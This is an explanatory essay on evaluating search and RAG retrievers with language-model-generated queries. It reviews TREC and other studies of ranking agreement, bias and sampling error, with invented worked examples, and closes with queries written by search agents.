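Generated queries often give the wrong scores, but a developer who only wants to choose between two retrievers may not need accurate ones. The argument for using them anyway goes like this:

1. To choose a system, a developer needs to know which one is better, not its true score.
2. An error that affects all systems alike leaves their order unchanged.
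3. A query set that gives wrong scores can therefore still identify the better system.

Knowing which system ranks higher is enough when the systems are similar in speed and price. If one of them adds two seconds to every search, the developer also needs to know how much better its results are.

The second premise is true, but it helps only if generated queries affect all systems alike. For example, BM25 might find the right document for 50% of real queries, and a dense retriever for 55%.

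| Queries | BM25 | Dense | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50% | 55% | Dense |
| Generated, 20 points easier for both | 70% | 75% | Dense |
| Generated, 30 points easier for BM25 and 15 for dense | 80% | 70% | BM25 |

One system's measured lead over another is its real lead plus the difference between the errors in their scores. The order reverses when the generated queries favour the weaker system by more than the real lead. There is good reason to expect some bias, because wording copied from the source document helps BM25 most, and concepts taken from the answer may do the same. There may also be a same-model bias, where a system built on the language model that wrote the queries handles that model's phrasing unusually well.

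The reversal in Warsaw depended on three queries, too few to show whether generated queries rank retrieval systems correctly. Larger tests exist, and contest organisers already rely on generated queries. According to Upadhyay (2026), the test set for TREC's 2025 contest in retrieval-augmented generation consisted of 105 long requests that language models wrote from clusters of real queries.

### The TREC 2023 test

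The first large test was part of a TREC contest in searching 138 million web passages. The organisers mixed real queries from Bing users with generated ones (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track*). They sampled 1,000 passages, had GPT-4 rate how well each made sense on its own, and dropped those with low ratings. GPT-4 then wrote one query for each remaining passage. A smaller model, T5, wrote 100 for each, and the organisers picked T5 queries that matched earlier real queries in length and the number of words shared with the passage.

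Professional assessors then rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages.

| | Real | T5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries the assessors considered | 147 | 48 | 49 |
| Queries they kept | 51 | 13 | 18 |
| Share kept | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| Average length in words | 5.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Passages per query judged at least related | 120 | 72 | 78 |

Craswell and colleagues point out that selecting usable generated queries took human effort. The assessors rejected real queries at about the same rate as GPT-4's, so the rejection rate is not evidence that GPT-4's queries were worse. But the results apply to a filtered set, and a team without assessors would also keep the two-thirds that the assessors rejected.

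The contest compared 35 sets of search results, treated here as 35 systems for simplicity. The ranking from the 31 generated queries and the ranking from the 51 real ones had a tau of 0.85, which means they put about 45 of the 595 pairs of systems in opposite orders.

Some of those 45 reversals are probably due to chance. *NormasTCU* (2026), which presents a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, cites Voorhees's conclusion that about 50 queries are generally too few to compare systems stably by the share of relevant documents in the first ten results. Two samples of real queries this small would also have ranked some pairs of systems differently. The organisers did not report how many pairs, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement came from the generated queries.

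The organisers also looked for same-model bias. They grouped the systems by whether they used a GPT model, T5, both or neither, and plotted each system's score on real queries against its score on generated ones. Systems based on GPT scored slightly too high on GPT-4's queries. T5's queries showed almost no bias towards systems based on T5. Systems that used neither model scored a little too low on the generated queries as a whole, but this had little effect on the ranking. Craswell and colleagues saw no clear evidence of same-model bias. However, with only 18 queries from one model and 13 from the other, a moderate bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

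### Bias from queries and bias from labels

In the TREC test, people judged the results for every query, whether a person or a model had written it, so the test isolated the effect of the queries. Most generated tests change the labels as well as the queries, and the labels can favour a system independently of the queries.

| What differs between the two tests | What stays the same | What a change in the ranking could reflect |
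|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the queries | People supply the labels | Bias from the queries |
| Who supplied the labels | The queries | Bias from the labels |
| Both | Nothing | Either one, or both together |

Four of the TREC researchers reused the same 82 queries to separate the two. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) added relevance labels from GPT-4 and compared them with the assessors' labels. This gave 5,740 scores, one for each combination of query, system and type of label. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered a score. Mean average precision (MAP) is higher when a system ranks more of the relevant passages near the top.

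| Factor | Effect on nDCG | Effect on MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 supplied the labels | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Extra effect of GPT-4's labels on GPT-based systems | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |

GPT-4 judged more leniently than the assessors. This was the largest effect, but it does the least harm to a ranking because it raised the scores of all types of system. Only the effect in the last row is favouritism, and it is statistically significant on only one of the two measures. An advantage of 0.032 could still matter, because many neighbouring systems in the contest differed by less than 0.01 on MAP.

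Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's queries consistently favoured GPT-based systems. They base this on plots of the same 18 queries in which Craswell and colleagues had seen only a slight overestimate. Their statistical model cannot test for this bias, because it has no term for the combination of a GPT-4 query and a GPT-based system. Same-model bias from labels therefore has some statistical support, but same-model bias from queries is still only suspected. Rahmani and colleagues say that the biases matter more for estimating a system's true score than for comparing systems.

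Other studies of model-made labels also report good agreement. For *STCALIR* (2026), a collection of Algerian legal texts, researchers ranked 11 varied systems with partly model-made labels and again with human labels. The two rankings agreed at a tau of 0.82 to 0.89. This result is encouraging for teams that have real queries but need labels, but it isn't evidence about generated queries.

A test that accepts only the source document has its own label bias, because it most penalizes the system that is best at finding other relevant passages. TREC's assessors gave credit for those passages, so the tau of 0.85 is not evidence that such a test ranks systems correctly.

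### Searches for a forgotten name

Some searches do have only one correct answer. In a tip-of-the-tongue search, for example, someone who remembers a film's plot but not its title may post a long description on a forum and ask others to name it. The film is the only correct result whether a person or a model writes the description, so labeling is much less of a problem, and researchers can compare model-written queries directly with forum posts.

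In *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write such posts. In most versions, they gave the model a summary of the film's Wikipedia page and asked it to play someone who had seen the film long ago and forgotten its name. They then ranked 40 retrieval systems with the generated posts and, separately, with real forum posts about the same films. They tried 13 combinations of prompt and settings, including these five.

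| Instructions to the model | Wikipedia summary | Tau with forum posts | Distance from forum style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rules | No | 0.26 | 0.090 |
| Six example posts | No | 0.15 | 0.058 |
| Six example posts | Yes | 0.46 | 0.030 |
| Fourteen rules | Yes | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Fourteen rules, half of them optional | Yes | 0.76 | 0.026 |

The tau values are calculated from rankings of the systems by MRR. The last column measures how much the two sets of posts differ in their mix of content, such as plot details, doubts and personal memories. A lower number means a closer match.

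All five rows come from the same language model, yet tau ranges from 0.15 to 0.76, so whether generated queries rank systems correctly depends heavily on the prompt. Making half of the rules optional raised tau by 0.10. How closely the queries matched the forum's style was a poor guide to how well they ranked systems. With a Wikipedia summary, queries from the prompt with six example posts matched the style almost as well as those from the best prompt, but ranked systems much less accurately.

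The team chose the final prompt partly for its high tau, so 0.76 is probably a slight overestimate. Telling good prompts from bad ones also required collecting forum posts first. When the researchers adapted the final prompt to landmarks and people, tau on MRR fell to 0.60 and 0.64. These comparisons used only 22 and 70 forum posts, so part of the drop may be noise.

TREC later used the method in a contest. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 32 systems on 622 queries. Language models wrote 300 of the queries, and another 172 were forum posts about films. Assessors wrote the other 150 after seeing a picture of a film, celebrity or landmark that they recognised but could not name.

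| Query sets compared | Tau |
|---|---|
| Forum posts and model-written queries | 0.85 |
| Forum posts and assessors' queries | 0.70 |
| Assessors' queries and model-written queries | 0.74 |

The model-written queries reproduced the forum's ranking of retrieval systems better than queries that people had written on request. This is the best evidence in favour of generated queries, and it is more impressive because the forum posts were all about films, while the models wrote about 50 kinds of thing, including clouds and cheeses. The result also shows that queries written by people are not necessarily a good substitute for real searches.

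Generated queries rank systems more accurately in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers ranked 27 systems in each of three languages, using eight combinations of prompt and source text. Average tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 for Chinese, 0.58 to 0.74 for Korean, and 0.44 to 0.55 for Japanese. Writing the instructions in English instead of the target language improved results for Japanese, but usually not for Chinese. A team therefore can't assume that queries from a prompt validated in English will rank systems correctly in another language. When the researchers could not find 150 real posts in a language, they filled the gap with machine translations from English, so part of the "real" set was also artificial.

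### A test set that favoured some systems

Generated queries worked less well for two teams in the 2025 contest. The organisers had given participants three sets of queries for developing their systems. Two contained forum posts about films, and the third was the previous year's test set, which included model-written queries about films, landmarks and celebrities.

In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps of the University of Amsterdam report that deleting expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "I think", from queries before running BM25 raised nDCG@10 by 25% on the third development set but by only about 3% on the official test. The gains on the two sets of forum posts were 12% and 8%, neither statistically significant. Many queries in the third development set had more than 12 such expressions, while most test queries had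 five or fewer.

The team also reordered BM25's first 100 results with a dense model. This lowered Hit@10 by 27% on the third development set but raised it by 11% on the official test. Sotic and Kamps conclude that developers who rely on model-written queries risk overfitting by adopting changes that suit the model's phrasing and little else.

The warning is sensible, but two problems weaken the evidence for it. First, Sotic and Kamps describe the official test as real, human queries, whereas Arguello and colleagues state that language models wrote 300 of its 622 queries. Sotic and Kamps therefore compared a set they believe is mostly model-written with one that is nearly half model-written. Second, the reversal on dense reranking depends on the measure. Hit@10 on the test rose from about 113 queries to 125, but nDCG@10 fell from 0.126 to 0.119, so the reranker put more of the right pages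 in the first ten results but ranked them less well overall.

A second team, Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026), provides stronger evidence in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*. They ran three kinds of retrieval on the same development sets. In the third, a language model reads the query and names the Wikipedia article from memory. The table shows how often the right article was among the first 1,000 results.

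| Development set | BM25 | Dense | Language model names the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, first set | 45% | 48% | 14% |
| Forum posts, second set | 45% | 51% | 17% |
| Set with model-written queries | 77% | 65% | 64% |

Dense retrieval did better than BM25 on both sets of forum posts, but BM25 did better on the third set. Compared with their average scores on the forum posts, BM25 scored 32 points higher on the third set, dense retrieval 15 points higher and the language model 48 points higher. This error does not affect all systems equally, so the argument from the start of this section fails here. A developer who used only the third set would have chosen BM25 over dense retrieval. They would also have thought the language model was nearly as good as dense retrieval, although it found a third as many of the articles that forum users wanted.

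The main cause may be the popularity of the subjects rather than the wording of the queries. The model-written queries described subjects from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, whereas people often ask about a film on a forum because it is obscure. A language model is more likely to identify a famous landmark than a forgotten comedy, whether a person or a model wrote the description. If popularity is the cause, a better prompt will not correct the ranking, but sampling less popular pages might.

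The overfitting that Sotic and Kamps describe also suggests a limit to every agreement figure in this section. Researchers calculate tau for a fixed group of systems, but a development team tries one change after another and keeps whatever raises the score. If the generated queries contain too many "maybes", deleting them will look like an improvement, and each such change makes the team's system fit the generated queries a little better than it fits real ones. A set that ranked systems well before this tuning may no longer do so.

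### Many queries with little variety

Generating more queries does not always make a ranking more reliable, because a language model tends to produce similar queries each time. *Query-Gen-LLM* (Zendel, Al Lawati and colleagues, 2025) provides the code and data from a study of how varied model-written queries are. Eight models wrote queries for 12 backstories. Two of the five methods asked only for the first query a searcher would type, and repeated the request 50 or 100 times. The researchers left both methods out of their analysis because the queries varied little in wording and differed substantially from those people wrote.

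In the remaining methods, the researchers asked directly for varied queries. In some, they requested a long list of queries, averaging five words each, from "a diverse group of users". In another, they specified the searcher's skill, knowledge of the topic and type of query, an idea they took from DataMorgana.

Repeated queries make a ranking look more certain than it is. If 100 requests produce only five different queries for an information need, the test contains only five pieces of evidence about that need. Treating the 100 as independent gives a margin of error more than four times too small. A retriever that happens to handle the most common wording well could rank first because of that one query.

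*Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* reports that a model's queries missed some of the variety in people's queries but retrieved similar sets of documents, with an overlap of up to 71.1% when each query contributed its first 100 results. Both studies compare queries and documents rather than the order of systems, so they bear on rankings only indirectly.

### Ranking RAG systems

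Developers of RAG systems usually have a narrower choice than contest organisers, because they already have a retriever and want to know how many passages it should return or which language model should write the answers. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested synthetic questions for both decisions on four datasets. Two were public question-answering datasets based on Wikipedia, and two contained questions people had asked internal assistants at Pega, a software company. GPT-4o wrote about 100 questions and reference answers for each dataset, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with those from about 100 human questions.

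The first experiment used a single dense retriever, set to return one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, however poorly they matched the question. These are the average values of tau across the four datasets.

| Measure | What it scores | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Wording shared by the answer and the reference answer | 0.84 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning of the two answers | 0.67 |
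| Context precision | Whether useful passages rank first | 0.08 |

Van Elburg and colleagues conclude that generated questions can be used to tune a retriever. But four settings make only six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.67. Across four datasets, an average of 0.84 is about what two perfect rankings and two with one swap would give, and 0.67 is what one swap in every dataset would give. The difference between the two measures therefore amounts to roughly two pairs out of 24.

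On a single dataset, a random order would reach a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. Luck is a poor explanation for the average across all four datasets, because random orders would average 0.83 or higher less than once in 3,000 attempts. But a simpler explanation than good questions is that settings that returned more passages usually gave better answers on both the human and the generated questions. Any questions on which extra passages helped would have produced much the same order. The experiment did not include BM25, a hybrid system or a second dense model, so its results don't apply to choosing between types of retriever.

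Context precision is the only one of the three measures that scores retrieval directly, and the two rankings on it were almost unrelated. All four settings scored high on the generated questions, because the first passage was usually enough to answer them. On most of the human datasets, one passage was often not enough, and the setting that returned only one did clearly worse. A developer who relied on context precision on the generated questions might have returned a single passage to save money, which would have given users worse answers.

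The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five language models as answer writers. The two rankings often disagreed, and tau was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the questions and answers GPT-4o wrote may favour its own style. That cannot be the full explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that ignore the reference answer.

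The human benchmark may be part of the problem. For the two Pega datasets, an expert produced the reference answers by editing an existing assistant's answers. The edited versions may still resemble the output of whichever model powered that assistant, and so favour similar models. Five models give only ten pairs to compare, which is too few to separate these explanations.

### Errors among the best systems

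Studies with dozens of systems have enough pairs, but their agreement figures can be misleading for another reason. In this invented example, each of ten systems has one Hit@5 score on real queries and another on generated ones.

| System | Real queries | Generated queries | Real rank | Generated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 86% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 78% | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 76% | 90% | 3 | 1 |
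| D | 65% | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 58% | 68% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 50% | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| G | 42% | 52% | 7 | 7 |
| H | 33% | 43% | 8 | 8 |
| I | 25% | 35% | 9 | 9 |
| J | 12% | 22% | 10 | 10 |

The two rankings agree on the order of 42 of the 45 pairs and disagree on three, so tau is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87, which is higher than the figure from TREC 2023. But the three reversed pairs are A and B, A and C, and B and C, so tau among those three systems is −1. These are the only pairs that matter to a developer looking for the best system.

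Adding weak systems raises tau further. With ten more systems that come last in the same order on both sets, tau rises to 0.97, but the developer still picks C. The researchers who ranked 40 systems for tip-of-the-tongue searches deliberately damaged some of them to widen the range. In the 2025 contest, nDCG ranged from zero to 0.68, and any sensible set of queries would correctly order systems that far apart.

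The same thing could in principle happen with the 35 systems in TREC 2023. If the generated queries had exactly reversed the order of the ten best systems and ranked the rest correctly, 45 pairs would have been reversed and tau would have been 0.85, the figure that the organisers reported. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the reversals were probably spread more widely. But only a separate comparison of the leading systems could rule it out, because the overall tau would be the same either way.

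When Japanese tip-of-the-tongue queries were generated with Japanese instructions and articles, systems' scores on real and generated queries had an average correlation of 0.95 but an average tau of only 0.45. A tau of 0.45 means that more than a quarter of the pairs of systems were in the wrong order. The correlation can still be high if strong systems score well on both sets and weak ones score badly, even when many systems swap ranks with their neighbours.

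Choosing the wrong system from two close competitors often makes little difference to performance. In the invented example, choosing C instead of A loses four percentage points. The loss can't exceed the amount by which the generated queries inflate the weaker system's score relative to the stronger one's, because with a larger real lead the stronger system would still have ranked first. If a developer knows that this amount is at most two or three points, a ranking from generated queries is good enough for most purposes, and any larger measured lead reflects a real difference unless it is due to chance.

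The difficulty is that generated queries favour some retrievers over others by widely varying amounts. The effect is probably small when the candidates are versions of one retriever, since the wording of the queries should help or hurt them about equally. It can be large when they work in different ways. On the development sets that Zhou and colleagues used, BM25 led dense retrieval by 12 points on the model-written queries but trailed it by four on the forum posts, a difference of about 16 points.

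## Relating a synthetic score to real use

The mix of queries in a test also affects which retriever scores highest. Suppose two systems have these Hit@5 scores on a generated test, where every query that isn't specific counts as colloquial.

| System | Specific queries | Colloquial queries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If half of the test queries are specific, A averages 0.725 and B averages 0.75. A developer who saw only the averages would choose B, but the even split may just be a generator setting.

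### Weighting by query type

To estimate accuracy in use, a developer can weight a system's accuracy on each type of query by how common that type is among real queries:

**expected accuracy = sum over all types of (share of real queries × accuracy on that type)**

If 80% of real queries are specific, A's expected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86, and B's is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.81.

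| Share of specific queries | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.635 | 0.71 |

On average, A scores 0.10 higher than B on specific queries and 0.15 lower on colloquial ones, so A is better overall only if more than 60% of queries are specific.

Developers can use generated queries to measure retrieval accuracy on each type of query, because a language model can write as many of each type as they want. Finding out what share of real queries each type makes up requires observing real queries. This takes fairly little work, since someone has to sort a sample of queries into types but doesn't have to find the right document for each one.

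If 75 of 100 real queries are specific, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 66% to 84%. The whole interval is above 60%, so A is the better choice if the accuracies are right. If 65 of 100 are specific, the interval runs from about 56% to 74%. It includes 60%, so either A or B could be better, but a wrong choice would lose little accuracy. B would lead by one point at 56%, and A by three and a half at 74%.

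The formula also assumes that generated queries of each type are as hard as real queries of the same type. In the next table, 70% of real queries are specific, and only the accuracy on colloquial queries varies.

| Accuracy on real colloquial queries | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on generated ones | 0.815 | 0.790 |
| 20 points lower for both systems | 0.755 | 0.730 |
| 30 points lower for A, 10 points lower for B | 0.725 | 0.760 |

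As with any generated test, only an unequal loss changes the order, but accurate shares can't correct for it.

Reweighting by topic would not have closed the gap in Warsaw, because retrieval was less accurate on student queries than on generated ones even within most topics. Also, 7.5% of the student queries were about the academic calendar, a topic with no generated questions, so there was no accuracy figure to weight.

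### What a small authentic sample adds

Authentic queries with known correct documents measure accuracy directly. If a system succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent queries, the 95% confidence interval extends about this far on either side of *p*:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

At 55% accuracy on 100 queries, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 45% and 65%. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries.

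| Authentic queries | Margin at 55% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

A hundred queries are enough to reveal a large problem, such as the drop of about 30 points in Warsaw, but rarely enough to choose between two similar retrievers.

When two retrievers run the same queries, only the queries on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that in a sample of 100 queries, A finds ten documents that B misses, and B finds four that A misses. A leads by six points, but if the two were equally good, one of them would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. If they disagree on a tenth of queries, a two-point lead needs nearly 1,000 queries to be statistically significant.

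These figures hold only if the queries are independent. If 25 people supply four queries each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 queries give about as much information as 63 independent ones. The margin of error at 55% accuracy then grows from 10 points to 12. Asking 100 people for one query each avoids this.

Dividing a small sample by type makes the margins of error much wider. If 30 of the 100 queries are colloquial and the system succeeds on 15 of them, the margin of error for that type is 18 points. A developer who already knows each type's share of queries can collect extra colloquial ones to measure accuracy on them more precisely, then use the weighted formula so that the extra queries don't distort the total.

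The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If people write shorter queries in a survey than they would send to the system, collecting more survey queries will narrow the interval but won't correct the bias this causes.

Tests of complete RAG systems are often small because each question is expensive to run. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a test at a scientific facility that used 50 questions generated from the facility's documents. Comparing five systems on them took about 5,000 calls to language models. The evaluation also uses questions copied word for word from staff, to measure how well performance on the generated questions carries over to real ones. Samples this small can reveal a large drop in performance but not a small one.

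### The Warsaw checklist

Kucia and Gawlik recommend five steps before launching a RAG system:

1. Generate questions from the documents to check that the system can retrieve across the whole collection.
2. Collect 50 to 100 authentic queries from the intended users, or from people who can stand in for them.
3. Compare the two sets by topic, length, range of source pages, and share of queries that a page can answer.
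4. Choose the retrieval design to suit the authentic queries, taking speed into account.
5. Add strict rules for declining questions the system can't answer and for passing them to a person.

Their results support using generated questions to check coverage. The student queries that had a source page covered only 53 pages, so at least 112 of the 165 pages used to generate questions would have gone untested without those questions.

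The evidence also supports comparing the generated queries with the student queries, because all four differences were visible before anyone ran a retriever. Kucia and Gawlik measured the difference in topics with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets have the same mix of topics and 1 when they share none. It was 0.203 between the generated and student queries. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 on average, so sample size explains little of the gap. But a study of one chatbot can't show how large a drop in accuracy to expect from a given difference in topics.

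The recommended number of authentic queries is less well supported. Kucia and Gawlik collected 322 and did not report results for smaller samples. They also suggest that the queries need no formal annotation, which is true for comparing lengths and topics, but measuring accuracy requires someone to find the correct page for each query. Only about half of the student queries had a correct page. At that rate, 50 queries would leave about 26 to score and 100 would leave about 51. At 55% accuracy, the margins of error would be about 19 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

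They also did not test whether other people can stand in for users. A staff member who knows the official name of every form may write queries that few students would.

The step of choosing a retrieval design has the weakest support, because the apparent reversal between retrievers depended on three queries. A team could also misread this step as advice to choose a design by query length, which the Danish results contradict. Testing the candidate designs on the team's own authentic queries is safer. If a slower design shows no benefit there, the team has little reason to use it.

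Some student queries had no source page, which shows that the system needs rules for declining questions but doesn't show which rules would work. Kucia and Gawlik also cite another university's chatbot that left out crucial information when it had to answer outside its knowledge. They did not test any rule for declining, and a strict one might turn away students whose questions the system could have answered.

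### Similar wording, similar results and similar rankings

Length and topic are only two of the ways to compare generated queries with real ones. The taxonomy by Kruff and colleagues separates whether generated queries look like real ones from whether they perform like them. Performance covers both the documents that queries retrieve and the scores or rankings that systems receive, so a developer has three separate questions to answer.

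| What should match | One measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Jaccard similarity of the words | Words that both queries contain, divided by all the different words in either |
| Results | Jaccard similarity of the results | The same calculation with retrieved documents instead of words |
| Usefulness for ranking systems | Kendall's tau | How far the two query sets put the same systems in the same order |

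In the parking example, suppose a resident types "visitor permit refund" and a dense retriever returns three pages. Here are two generated queries with invented results from the same retriever.

| Generated query | Words in common | Top-three pages in common |
|---|---|---|
| visitor permit renewal | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 1 of 5 (0.20) |
| guest pass money back | 0 of 7 (0.00) | 3 of 3 (1.00) |

"Visitor permit renewal" is closer to the real query in wording, but it expresses a different need and mostly retrieves different pages. "Guest pass money back" retrieves exactly the same pages as the real query, though the two have no words in common.

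A set of generated queries like "guest pass money back" could still rank systems wrongly, even though the dense retriever would get similar results on generated and real queries. BM25 would find the refund page for the resident's query, but not for the generated one if the page contains none of its words. The generated set would then rank dense retrieval first, even if BM25 was better on real queries.

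Synthetic and real queries can also rank systems similarly when the queries themselves have little in common. TREC's 2025 tip-of-the-tongue track tested searches for things whose names the searcher had forgotten. Its model-written queries covered many kinds of thing, yet they ranked systems much as forum posts about films did, even though a query about a cheese has little reason to share words or results with one about a film.

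Kruff and colleagues used four datasets to measure how closely different checks of similarity between generated and real queries agree. Measures of similar wording and measures of similar results had an average correlation of only 0.41. The wording measures agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.47, partly because some count shared words and others compare meaning. A claim that generated queries are "similar" to real ones therefore means little without the name of the measure.

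Standard retrieval scores such as nDCG and MRR had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other, so reporting several of them adds little. Kruff and colleagues advise combining different kinds of measures, such as one of wording and one of retrieval performance. Their analysis compared individual pairs of queries, so it did not cover agreement on system rankings, which requires a whole set of queries and several systems. It also left out tests of whether people can tell real queries from simulated ones.

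### When a language model writes the search

All of these comparisons assume that test queries should resemble what people type. In agentic search, a language model reads the user's request and writes its own queries for the retriever. A resident might write:

> we had family over and I bought two books of those zone C guest things but only used one, can I do anything with the other

The agent might then search for "Zone C visitor parking permit refund unopened book". The retriever never receives the resident's wording, so a test that uses that wording as the query doesn't measure retrieval as it happens in this system.

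*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The agents' queries were still longer than people's web searches, which typically had two to four terms according to a 2009 study cited in the paper.

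Rewriting changes the shares in the weighted formula. If 40% of users' requests are specific and the agent turns 80% of the colloquial ones into specific queries, 88% of the queries that reach the retriever are specific.

| Shares used in the formula | Specific | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 40% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent's queries | 88% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If the developer weighted the scores by the users' requests, they would choose B, although A handles the agent's queries better. In agentic search, a language model writes the queries that the retriever receives, so test queries written by a language model can be more realistic than those written by a person.

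### A benchmark of agents' queries

The largest retrieval test of this kind is *Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026), from the AI search company Perplexity. It contains 70,000 queries in ten languages, run against 190 million web documents. Agents wrote the queries from real users' requests and the conversations around them. They differ from the usual synthetic queries because each began with a person's request rather than a document.

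The benchmark has three sets of relevance labels. The first marks a page as correct if an agent cited it, and the second uses the rankings from the production search system. The third combines both and adds a language model's judgments of other documents that retrievers returned.

Bykov tested 13 retrievers, including BM25-style word matching and several kinds of dense model. The retrievers ranked in largely the same order under all three sets of labels. This agreement is reassuring, but the labels are not independent. An agent is unlikely to cite a page that its search never returned, so a new retriever that finds better pages may get no credit for them. The extra judgments in the combined set reduce this problem, although that set also includes the production labels.

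The retrievers' ranking varied substantially between subjects, languages and types of query, so a single average over 70,000 queries can be as misleading as one over 100. Perplexity's *Q2D-Web Leaderboard* lets readers break the results down by category, so a team can look at the results for the queries most like its own.

Bykov also tested a smaller collection, made up of a third of the documents, chosen from those that the retrievers ranked highly. The order of the systems under the combined labels stayed the same, but recall in the first 1,000 results rose by 3 to 7 points, probably because fewer wrong documents were competing with the right ones. The smaller collection is good enough for ranking these retrievers, but its scores slightly overstate how well they do on the full collection.

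### Queries that depend on earlier results

An agent often searches several times for one request and can base later queries on what it has just read. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to a research search service used by agents. On average, 54% of the new terms in follow-up queries appeared in documents that earlier searches had returned. Some of these terms may have come from the model's own knowledge, since the measure only checks whether a term appears in the results.

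Concepts taken from the answer are therefore less of a problem when a test represents agents' follow-up queries than when it represents people's first queries. A person worried about mad cow disease is unlikely to put "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob" in a first search, but an agent may well use it in a second search after seeing it in the first set of results.

Recorded follow-up queries are also harder to reuse because they depend partly on what the old retriever returned. A new retriever would have given the agent different words to use in its next query. A test on recorded queries compares retrievers fairly on those queries, but it doesn't measure how each retriever would have changed the searches that followed. Measuring that requires running the agent with each retriever.

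Agents also search in different ways. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, Claude sent one query at a time, while the other three could send several at once. Grok averaged 4.55 queries per message and Claude 1.80. When the researchers ran models from the same companies through their APIs, Grok and DeepSeek also sent only one query at a time. Both the model and the software around it can therefore affect the queries, so queries from one product may be a poor test for another.

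Success per query can also differ from success per request. If an agent sends three queries per request and each has a 60% chance of finding the right page, the agent will find the page for 60% of requests if the three always succeed or fail together, and for 94% if they succeed independently. Two retrievers with the same Hit@5 can therefore lead an agent to the right page for very different shares of requests.

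### Where the needs come from

If a developer has a language model invent requests from the documents and then has an agent search for answers, the agent's queries will be worded like those in deployment. But the requests won't show what users want, because their topics come from the documents and they leave out anything the documents can't answer.

Existing collections of agents' queries differ in where the queries come from. Those in Q2D-Web come from the requests of a live product's users. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) presents queries that three agents wrote while answering questions from existing benchmarks, so its mix of information needs depends on how those benchmarks were made. The search company Keenable's benchmark, which Gusev, Petri and Styskin describe in *NEEDLE*, combines queries from real agents' logs with generated ones.

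A large log of agents' queries may not be a good record of people's needs. The 14.44 million requests that Ning and colleagues analysed came from only 558 internet addresses, and the service was built for research. Fewer than 0.4% of sampled queries closely resembled questions from four common benchmarks, so the log isn't mainly a record of those tests. But we can't tell from the log how many of the searches began with a person who wanted the answer.

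For a team building an agentic system, the most reusable test material is a set of real requests, each labeled with the pages that would satisfy it. When the team changes the model or its instructions, the new agent can write new queries from the same requests. The labels should be based on the request rather than the agent's query, because the agent can make mistakes when it rewrites the request. If it drops "Zone C" from the resident's search, the retriever may return a page that matches the query but gives the resident the rules for another zone.
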